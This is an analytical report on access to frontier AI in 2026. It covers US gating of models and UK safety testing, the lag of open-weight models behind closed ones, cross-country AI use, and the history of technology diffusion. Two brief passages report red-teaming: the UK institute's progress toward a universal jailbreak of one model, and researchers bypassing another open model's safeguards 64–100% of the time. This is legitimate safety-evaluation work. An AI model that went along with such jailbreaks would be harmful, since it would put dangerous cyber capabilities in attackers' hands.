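People outside the United States lost access to Fable and Mythos along with everyone else in June, and they could not take part in the GPT-5.6 preview. A London bank that met all of OpenAI's security standards would still have been excluded because of its location. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government, even an ally, could become a trusted partner.

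In late September, the White House asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to stop giving unreleased models to the UK AI Security Institute. The administration argued that the United States should be first to check American companies' models, according to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1.

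The administration lifted the restriction after about two weeks. By 11 October developers could again share models with Britain before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. But it was a bad time to lose a tester, because Mythos 5.1 was new and the institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Wanting to test models first is also a poor reason to shut out an ally, since two governments can test the same model at once.

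The reversal settled what Britain could do in October, but it gave no country a lasting right to test or use American models. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published two days after the news, outsiders still could not tell whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Whether this is licensing

In his article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Adam Conner makes the fullest case that the United States now licenses frontier models. He argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The government decides which models need review, who may use them early and when the public may have them, and the June directive shows what can happen to a company that doesn't cooperate. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets,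 also calls it "de facto licensing", according to Nolan. Even before the directive, Heath (2026) objected in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the executive order relied on broad presidential discretion and bypassed the usual rulemaking process.

The administration can point out that the order's text disclaims licensing and that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. It also has a serious security case. A model that finds flaws in power grids gives an advantage to whoever uses it first, and officials may know things about foreign hackers that a developer doesn't. Early access could let them warn utilities before attackers have the same tool. Even Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

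OpenAI's decision is the best test of how voluntary the system was. The company disliked the process and had planned a general launch, but it complied two weeks after its main competitor lost its best product. Even a modest risk of suspension could have been reason enough. If refusing had carried a one-in-five chance of a 60-day suspension, the expected delay would have been 12 days, the same as the delay OpenAI accepted. The company may also have shared some of the government's concerns or wanted its goodwill. Still, the government's power to take a product off the market made its request very different from an ordinary one.

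"Licensing in practice" fairly describes how the government treated the strongest closed models in June and early July. The evidence for later months is weaker. The 28 messages show that officials approved early users into September, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic needed permission to sell later models to the public. Developers can also publish a model's weights without any review, which a true licensing system would probably not allow.

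In other ways, a formal licence would be better for companies, because an applicant would normally know the criteria and the deadline, and could appeal. Conner worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or hold back a company while letting a rival release its product. Nobody has produced evidence that either has happened, but the partner list is secret, so no one outside the government could check.

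Some members of Congress want to replace the arrangement with a law. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency, rather than national security officials, to oversee frontier models in public. The White House has preferred to rely on promises from developers. On 30 September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a four-point plan built around independent audits and stronger internal controls.

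In July, Microsoft warned against premature restrictions on open weights. In December, its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, "under the rule of law", with safety standards set by governments. Such a law would openly create the requirement that the executive order disclaims. It could still be an improvement for developers and customers if it also gave them published rules, a time limit and a way to appeal.

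## How far behind the frontier the public is

The US government's interventions in June and July 2026 delayed customers' access to new models by 12 to 19 days. People who depend on open-weight models wait far longer even without government intervention, because other developers need months to build something as good. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 put that wait at two to ten months, and much of the spread comes from differences in how researchers measure it.

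### From a gap in scores to a gap in months

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single score, so that researchers can compare models over time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

On a graph, the best closed scores form a staircase, flat until a better model comes out and then jumping. The best open-weight scores form a lower staircase. The vertical distance between the two on a given day is the gap in points, and the horizontal distance is the gap in time. To find the second, take the best open model's score on date t, and look for the first date u on which a closed model had scored at least as much:

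lag = t − u.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this rule to an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out, so by 3 December it was 93 days. By then, Fable 5.2 had raised the best closed score to 368.

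A lag of this kind measures how long ago the frontier reached the level of the best open model. A hospital that wants to know when criminals will have an open model as good as Fable 5.2 needs a forecast, and the 93-day lag is only a rough guide to that date.

### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the average lag since January 2023 was about three months (3.5 in the detailed calculation), or 7 points. In May 2026 it estimated a lag of four months, or 8 points, for the first five months of that year. This is weak evidence that the gap had widened, because the 90% confidence interval for the first estimate ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months and the method had changed from averaging over score levels to averaging over days.

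The second pair of numbers also looks inconsistent. On Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose by about 14 points a year in the two years to September 2026. At that pace, a gain of 8 points takes nearly seven months.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI treats ties. Scores are uncertain, so it randomly redraws the benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts the open model as having caught up if that model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of the redraws. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the lag rose from four months to six.

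Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when its weights were released on 20 April 2026, 153 days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score. But if differences of up to three points count as ties, Kimi had also caught up with GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), and no closed model was clearly ahead of it until 5 February, 74 days before its release. The same scores therefore give a lag of either five months or two and a half. The tie rule also gives a shorter lag when scores are noisier, because noise produces more ties. The strict figure of six months is better for comparison with other people's estimates.

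The rest of the difference comes from uneven progress, which is sometimes faster and sometimes slower than the average of 14 points a year. OpenAI's models gained 8 points in the 112 days between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI compares its 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 259 days apart.

### Tests the developers have not seen

In 2026 a group of researchers compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. They set score thresholds on each, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after a closed model first crossed a threshold an open model did. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

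This is probably because open-model developers train their models to do well on the public tests, or because test questions end up in the training data. Epoch AI gives the same reason for thinking its own estimate is too low. If so, the figure from private tests is closer to what a user would notice on a new kind of task.

But some of the extra lag may be an artefact of how the models are tested. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes work less well. Many benchmarks also test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky early score. Eight to ten months is therefore better read as the upper end of the plausible range.

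A developer can also choose which tests to publish. In July 2026 Moonshot released results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). A selection from those 35 could have shown Kimi K3 either ahead of its rivals or behind them.

### The gap for hacking and other long jobs

Cyber capabilities matter most for decisions about gated access. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains the range. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, which had 32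 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours by AISI's estimate, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

A four-month lag can still mean a big difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it was released, but that it was "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

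In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The gap had not necessarily grown since July. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the gap as counted back from the present, and CAISI had already published a test of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. About a month of the gap would then be time since the model's release, which AISI's method leaves out.

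GLM-5.3 also helps show how much time Project Glasswing gave defenders. Writing for Anthropic in late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. By this account, defenders had a head start of less than six months. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its warning was right, but Epoch AI's Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 supports their account.

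AISI had warned in July that its estimate could not show whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the open model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with better defences, although neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 148 days later, a lag of about five months. The lag had not grown much, despite one of the biggest jumps AISI had seen.

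Outside security, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from the evaluator METR on the length of job a model can do, measured by how long the job takes a skilled person. The best closed models could do jobs about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. Closed models were doubling that length every 5.5 months, so the lag is

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

If a closed model can manage a 12-hour job, an open one can manage a job of about seven hours, and for a two-hour job the difference may not matter. Open models seem to lag more in visual reasoning. On a test of IKEA furniture assembly, Epoch AI found them about seven months behind in September 2026, though the test uses only 60 photographs.

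The table shows how much the choice of test and rule matters for the same model. The figures come from Epoch AI's scores, Raschka, AISI, and *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different Artificial Analysis index.

| Open-weight model | Shorter lag | Longer lag | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | None | 71 days | Whether a statistical tie counts |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.5 months | 9.8 months | Which benchmarks go into the index |
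| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | Almost 7 months | General tests or long cyberattacks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | About 5 months | General tests or long cyberattacks |

Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI measured a cyber gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its tests open models have since gained ground. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, estimated that Kimi K3 had cut the general gap to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the gap had grown since January 2025, but DeepSeek released R1 that month, and R1 came so unusually close to the frontier that the gap at almost any later date looks larger by comparison. A lag of three to seven months fits most of the evidence from 2026, with no clear trend.

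### The time before release

All of these estimates leave out the time before a closed model's public release. For someone who runs open weights, the full access lag is the time the closed model spends in internal use and gated access, plus the time an open model takes to match it after its public release.

For Mythos-level hacking, the last two add up to 211 days, or about seven months. For the first 63 days, only Anthropic's chosen partners had Mythos Preview, a model broadly comparable to Mythos 5. Kimi's weights came out 148 days after Mythos 5. Some partners, and Anthropic's own staff, had started even before the 211 days began.

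Internal use is much harder to date. Most developers announce a model on the day they start selling it, so outsiders don't learn when staff began using it. OpenAI's o3 was an exception to this pattern of announcement. Epoch AI's records show that OpenAI published o3's results on 20 December 2024 and released the model on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. This is a single case, and OpenAI may have kept improving o3 between those dates. Staff must also have had the model before December.

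The lag is even harder to measure for models that never go on sale. Epoch AI's list includes Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, but marks it as unreleased and gives it no index score. Famous proofs can sometimes help date what such models could do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, shows that by November 2026 Anthropic had a model that could prove it. In principle, the public catches up on the day a model on sale can do the same without help, but later models can learn the proof from the internet, so the test would need a new problem of similar difficulty.

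Developers could publish the date on which staff first used each model. This would reveal little about how the model works, but it would show competitors how far ahead the developer was. Without these dates, any estimate of how far the public is behind the true frontier is a minimum.

### Running a model at home

People with only a home computer wait longer for frontier capabilities than those with a rack of specialised chips. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If the best open models of any size trail the frontier by about four months, someone with a gaming computer could wait up to eight months longer than a company that can run the largest ones.

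Memory is the main obstacle to running a frontier-level model at home. One version of Gemma 4, which Google released in April 2026, has 31 billion weights. Stored at half a byte each, with some loss of precision, they take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 90 times as many. For home users to catch up, someone has to build a far smaller model with similar ability.

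The one-year figure predates models that work on their own for hours. Such a model may produce a lot of text before it finishes a job, which takes a long time on a slow machine. Fable 5 will be a good test of whether the pattern still holds. If it does, a model that can run on a gaming card should match Fable 5 by June 2027.

### Old capabilities get cheaper while the best stays expensive

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, according to Epoch AI research that Stewart summarised in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). For example, on tasks in AISI's cyber tests that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost $0.28, or 98% less. The gap was smaller between GLM-5.2, at $6.12 per task, and Opus 4.6, at $15.17.

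These comparisons make the cheap models look slightly better than they are, because they exclude every task that the cheap model sometimes failed. In the long network attack, V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when it was new.

The price of the best public model, by contrast, has risen. A job that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 cost about $16 on GPT-5.5 in April 2026, $30 on Fable 5 in June, and $24 on Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra by November. That is an increase of about 50% in seven months, even after the autumn price cuts. The newer models may need fewer attempts to finish a job, so the cost of a finished job may have risen less, or even fallen.

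A shortage of capacity could keep frontier prices high. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported estimates that the world's capacity to serve tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. The comparison is rough, but if it is close to right, developers will have to raise prices, limit usage or turn customers away. Any of these would make permission to use a model less useful to people who can't pay.

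Open models somewhat limit what closed developers can charge, because customers who can manage with a slightly worse model will switch if the price is too high. In September, Mozilla found that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on an Artificial Analysis index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla promotes open software, and list prices exclude the work of setting up a model. Still, that trade-off is attractive for routine work.

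### Whether the gap will last

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so how far the public lags behind the frontier depends heavily on what happens to a few of them. These companies have much less computing power than their American rivals. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese developers have partly made up for this by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

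A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that route. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

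Slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose one developer supplies the best open model and is always two months behind the frontier on the day of release. If it releases a new model every six months, the lag grows from two months to eight between releases and averages five. If it releases one a year, the lag grows to 14 months and averages eight. Other developers would fill some of the gaps between releases, but the Chinese ones face the same rule. A company with less computing power would probably also be further behind on the day of release.

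Smugglers may get around the rule. Stewart mentions trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Models that are already published will remain available, so any effect will show up in the next generation of open models, probably not before 2027.

Washington is also acting against distillation. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. How much a crackdown would slow these companies depends on how much they rely on distillation. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), an unnamed US official says Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Interconnects credits Kimi K3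 to Moonshot's steady work on data, algorithms and model design, which fits the second view better, but nobody has published a measurement that would settle the question.

Chinese companies may also stop giving their best models away. In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and claimed that it rivalled the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not release its weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba had already kept a top model closed in September 2025, when it offered Qwen3-Max only through its own service, according to Epoch AI's records. It published the weights of smaller Qwen models, which can attract developers while the company charges for its best one.

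Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term gap between open and closed models as more a question of economics than of ability, and expects closed developers to pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A developer gets neither feedback nor money from someone who downloads its model and runs it privately.

Mozilla, by contrast, found that the length of job open models could do was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. Few people expect that, and growth rates fitted to a handful of models can easily be wrong. Still, the figures show that open developers at least kept pace up to early 2026, before the new chip rule.

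American open-weight models could partly replace Chinese ones. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the best American open model. Fable 5 had reached the same score 175 days earlier, a lag almost three times as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro's at its release. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights and American models came no closer to the frontier than Ergo did, people who run their own models would wait about six months for each new level of capability instead of two or three.

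## Two centuries of diffusion statistics, and AI use today

A wait of two to ten months for an equally good model is very short by historical standards. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) also measured how much each country used a technology once it had arrived. It found that poor countries have been getting new technologies sooner, but the newer the technology, the further they trail rich countries in using it. Most people with an internet connection can now open a chatbot, so AI is a good test of whether that pattern still holds.

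### Reading two numbers off a curve

One of their graphs plots the number of telephone lines in each country, relative to the size of its economy, over time. On a logarithmic scale, each country's curve climbs steeply at first and then rises slowly and steadily. The curves have much the same shape, but some lie further to the right because the telephone arrived later, and some lie lower because people installed fewer telephones even after many decades. The sideways shift gives the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. The vertical shift gives the intensity of use, or how widely an economy uses the technology once it has arrived.

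Leaving out the adjustments for income and for country-wide trends, the curve is

y = a + bt + k ln(t − τ − D),

where y is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. All countries share b and k. Each has its own D and its own a, which sets the height of the curve and, after some rescaling, gives the intensity.

Researchers can use the last term to date an arrival that nobody recorded. The term rises quickly at first and then flattens; its slope is ten times as steep five years after arrival as it is after 50 years. A country whose curve is still bending sharply must therefore have started recently. Suppose a technology was invented in 1900 and a leading country adopted it in 1910. If another country's curve bends in 1960 the way the leader's did in 1920, ten years after adoption, the technology reached that country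 in about 1950, 50 years after its invention instead of 10. Many decades after arrival, the bend has almost gone and the curves run parallel, so any remaining difference in height comes from intensity.

### Lags shrank while the gap in use grew

Comin and Mestieri applied this in 139 countries to 25 technologies, ranging from a spinning machine of 1779 to the internet, which they date to 1983. They measured quantities, such as tonnes of steel or numbers of computers, rather than the share of people who have ever used something. They kept 1,189 of 1,841 country-technology pairs and dropped the rest as implausible or too imprecise. Most of the implausible ones lacked data from the early years, when the curve bends.

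The average lag was 42 years. It was 130 years for the spinning machine, 49 for the telephone, 14 for the personal computer and 6 for the internet.

They put the average intensity in non-Western countries at 47% of the level in 17 "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan. But that average seems to cover every pair in the sample, including the Western ones, which average 100% by construction. Without the Western pairs, it would be about 36%.

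The next table uses their fitted trend lines to show how both measures changed with the date of invention.

| Year of invention | Western lag | Non-Western lag | Non-Western intensity, relative to Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

The extra wait for non-Western countries fell from 42 years to about three, while their relative intensity fell by more than half. The decline may have been less steady than the table suggests. A single drop around 1860 could also fit the graphs, although a straight trend fits somewhat better.

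Within each technology, though, poor countries tend to catch up over time. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that the gap between countries in a typical technology narrowed by about 4% a year, a rate that would halve it in 17 years. They also found that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next, so poor countries that catch up in their use of telephones are still behind in newer technologies such as computers.

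### How much of the income gap this explains

Average income in the Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri put this increase at a factor of 3.9. To see how much of it diffusion could explain, they built a model economy whose output depends on which technologies it has and how intensively it uses them. In the model, the world's best technology starts to improve faster in 1765, which eventually raises growth from 0.2% to 2% a year. The two groups of countries differ only in their adoption lags and intensity of use, which follow the trend lines.

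| What changes after 1765 | Growth in the income ratio, 1820–2000 |
|---|---|
| Lags and intensity both follow their trends | 2.95 times |
| Neither changes | 2.1 times |
| Only lags change | Almost no growth |
| Only intensity changes | 3.5 times |
| Actual history | 3.9 times |

The well-known estimate that diffusion accounts for about 75% of the rise in the income gap comes from dividing 2.95, the factor by which diffusion widened the gap, by 3.9, the factor by which the gap widened overall. Comparing the logarithms of these factors, a common way to divide up growth, gives 79%, while comparing the increases (1.95 and 2.9) gives 67%.

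If intensity of use had stayed at its old level, faster arrival alone would have brought the income ratio in 2000 back to roughly its 1820 level (third row). Late arrival explains about half of the simulated divergence in the nineteenth century, but low use caused the divergence in the twentieth.

### What the model takes as given

None of this explains why some countries use technologies so little, and Comin and Mestieri say they don't try to explain it. They take each adoption lag as given, and intensity is what remains after they allow for the lag, the country's income and its general trends. Low intensity could reflect a tax on imported machines, expensive credit, too few roads for cars, or an old industry with political influence.

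Poverty could also cause low use, rather than the reverse. The main version of the model assumes that use rises in proportion to income. When Comin and Mestieri estimated the relationship instead, use rose 1.6 to 2 times as fast as income, but intensity still declined for newer technologies, by 0.44% per year of invention instead of 0.50%. So low income alone probably doesn't produce the trend. But something else, such as bad schools, could hold down both incomes and the use of machines, and the simulation would then wrongly attribute the resulting income gap to technology. We therefore can't conclude that supplying the machines would have eliminated three-quarters of the divergence.

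The curves also don't show whether adoption was low because people were denied permission, as when a patent holder refused to sell, or for another reason, such as villages having no electricity.

### An update that includes mobile networks

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo from the UN's intellectual property agency, extended the method to 31 technologies. It found an average lag of 41 years and an average intensity of 53%, both close to the earlier averages. But it also found that developing countries are catching up in intensity for technologies invented after 1990. Their intensity in 4G mobile networks averaged 135% of the level in advanced economies.

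The three technologies behind this finding are 2G, 3G and 4G, and the data for them count everyone who lives within range of a network, including people who can't afford a phone. The finding would be very good news for AI if it measured use, but it measures availability. The data for the other 28 technologies mostly measure quantities in use or output, apart from procedures such as kidney transplants, which are counts of operations. In the same study, intensity was 44% for the internet and 50% for personal computers, so the digital technologies with better data on actual use still show a large gap.

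### How many people use AI

For AI, the best comparison across countries comes from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The first three rows below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last row comes from news reports on the September edition. Its figure for the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) is from the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026), and its figure for the Global South is from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

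| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | South as a share of North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 56% |

Microsoft calls this a widening divide, and the gap has grown in percentage points. But Comin and Mestieri measure intensity as a ratio, and the ratio for AI use has barely changed over the past year, with poor countries still well behind.

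It is also too early to say whether this is a gap in intensity. AI use in the North rose about six points in a year. If it had grown at the same pace before 2025, it would have passed the South's current 16.2% about two years before the South did. The South might therefore be following the same curve two years late, or it might level off lower. Comin and Mestieri could distinguish a delay from a lower plateau only because they had decades of data in which the curves flattened, and AI use is still climbing almost everywhere.

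Much of the gap comes from unequal internet access. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. Dividing the rates of AI use by those figures gives roughly 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South, which raises the South's rate from 56% of the North's to 77%. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, skills, management and institutions as further obstacles, and argues that developing countries can gain most from cheap AI adapted to particular tasks and local languages. If that is right, earlier access to frontier models would do little for most people in these countries.

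Living near the frontier developers doesn't seem to help much either. The United States ranked 21st in AI use in the second quarter, at 33.0%, far behind the United Arab Emirates (73.3%) and Singapore (64.3%). South Korea rose from 30.7% in late 2025 to 40.6%, and Microsoft links the start of this surge to GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. Models have also improved in Japanese. On a general-knowledge test, GPT-3.5 scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese, while GPT-4o scored 89% and 80%. People in both countries could use the older models, but those models worked less well for them than for English speakers. The timing of South Korea's rise fits Microsoft's explanation, though national AI policies and heavy publicity could also have caused it.

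OpenAI's own data were more hopeful. In September 2025 the company reported that ChatGPT use had been growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. This is compatible with the widening gap in percentage points that Microsoft reported, because fast percentage growth from very few users can still add few people.

Microsoft bases its figures on data from devices running its software, adjusted for each country's mix of devices and internet access. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft fills in the regional average where it has too little data. Several countries in sub-Saharan Africa therefore have identical values, so the figures can't show which of them have higher AI use. Our World in Data also notes that the figures leave out AI built into other software, such as office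 programs. The figures also count a person who asked a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who uses one all day.

### How much they use it

Anthropic's data come closer to measuring intensity because they count conversations. Its usage index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country with 1% of that population and 2% of the use scores 2. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported scores of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Per working-age person, Singapore used Claude 23 times as much as Nigeria. This gap is far bigger than any in Microsoft's table, though part of it may be due to Nigerians preferring other chatbots.

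AI use tracks income closely across countries. In January, Anthropic (2026) found no sign that low-use countries were catching up. By February, the 20 countries with the highest use per person had increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48% (Anthropic, 2026). There is no evidence that the gap is narrowing, though a three-point change in a few months is only weak evidence that it is widening.

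American states, by contrast, did converge. Anthropic modelled a state's index in one quarter as its index in the previous quarter raised to a power β, and estimated β at about 0.77. At that rate, a state with twice the average use would fall to 1.7 times the average after three months and 1.09 times after two years. For important technologies of the twentieth century, β was about 0.99, and they took about half a century to spread evenly across the country. Chance probably made convergence look faster than it was in the first estimate, since a small state with unusually low use in August will seem to catch up by November. With data up to February, Anthropic raised its estimate of how long states will take to reach equal use of Claude from 2–5 years to 5–9, which would still be much faster than the earlier technologies. People in Mississippi and Massachusetts can buy the same plans in the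 same language and mostly have reliable electricity, while a subscription takes a much larger share of income in Nigeria than in either state.

Users may also get better with practice. Conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for newer users, or 4 points after Anthropic adjusted for the task, model, country and other factors. But Claude judged which conversations succeeded, and people who had found it useless would mostly have stopped using it.

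### Who uses the strongest models

Most people who use AI don't use the best model they could buy. This spring, before Fable 5 came out, Opus was the strongest class of Claude on general sale. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that Opus handled 54% of sessions in its coding tool but only 10% of conversations in its chat app and in Cowork, a tool for longer office tasks. Price explains part of this. In February, paying users of the app, who could all choose Opus, used it 51% of the time. Once Mythos Preview existed, even paying users who chose Opus weren't using the most capable model.

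People use the strongest models disproportionately for well-paid work. For each extra $10 in a task's usual hourly wage, the share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points in the app and 2.8 points in the API. Tasks from the best-paid third of occupations also used about twice as many tokens per conversation as those from the worst-paid third. There were big exceptions. For example, pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used a twentieth as many tokens. Anthropic infers the occupation from the task, so a student asking for help with a spreadsheet can count as an accountant.

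A survey of about 9,700 Claude users, linked to their activity, avoids that problem by asking people their occupation. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and 23% were managers, compared with 7%. Few were drivers, cooks or builders. The survey excluded infrequent users, so it describes heavier users rather than everyone who has tried Claude.

We can learn much less about employers from AI companies' data. Anthropic's business figures cover only customers who connect to it directly, not those who buy Claude through a cloud provider. Official surveys fill some of that gap. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 13.5% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024, and 20% in 2025. In 2024, the figure was 41% for firms with 250 or more employees and 11% for those with 10 to 49. But these surveys, like Microsoft's data, mostly record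 whether someone uses AI. A bank with thousands of programmers using Opus and a bakery that writes its menus with a free chatbot would each count as one firm using AI.

### Use where services are blocked

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in China, Russia or Iran, so their data can't measure how much people there use AI. In Microsoft's data, which partly covers these countries, the share of people using AI grew by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, compared with 18% worldwide. Our World in Data cautions that Microsoft's coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, so these growth rates could be quite inaccurate.

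Some people in these countries reach American services through software that hides their location, and others use substitutes. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) found that DeepSeek, whose models are free to use, was strongest in China and in countries such as Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus. People there still use AI despite the block on American services, but the block has probably kept many of them on models some months behind the frontier. Microsoft's figures can't show that difference, because someone in Tehran using DeepSeek and someone in Oslo paying for the best model on sale each count as one user.

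## Technologies that began closed: military secrets, monopolies and patents

Individual cases often show who had a technology first, what they withheld and what made them stop withholding it, which national statistics do not. In most of the cases below, outsiders waited two to ten years for access.

### A GPS signal made worse on purpose

The US military launched its first Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites in the 1970s. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace in 1983, killing 269 people, President Ronald Reagan promised civilian aircraft free use of GPS once it was working.

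Civilians got a worse GPS signal than the military did. A GPS receiver measures its distance from each satellite by how long the signal takes to arrive. Under a policy called Selective Availability, the military varied the time on the satellites' clocks. Radio waves travel about 30 metres in 100 billionths of a second, so a tiny clock error could make a receiver report the wrong street. Military receivers had keys that removed the error, and were accurate to about 21 metres 95% of the time, compared with 100 metres for everyone else.

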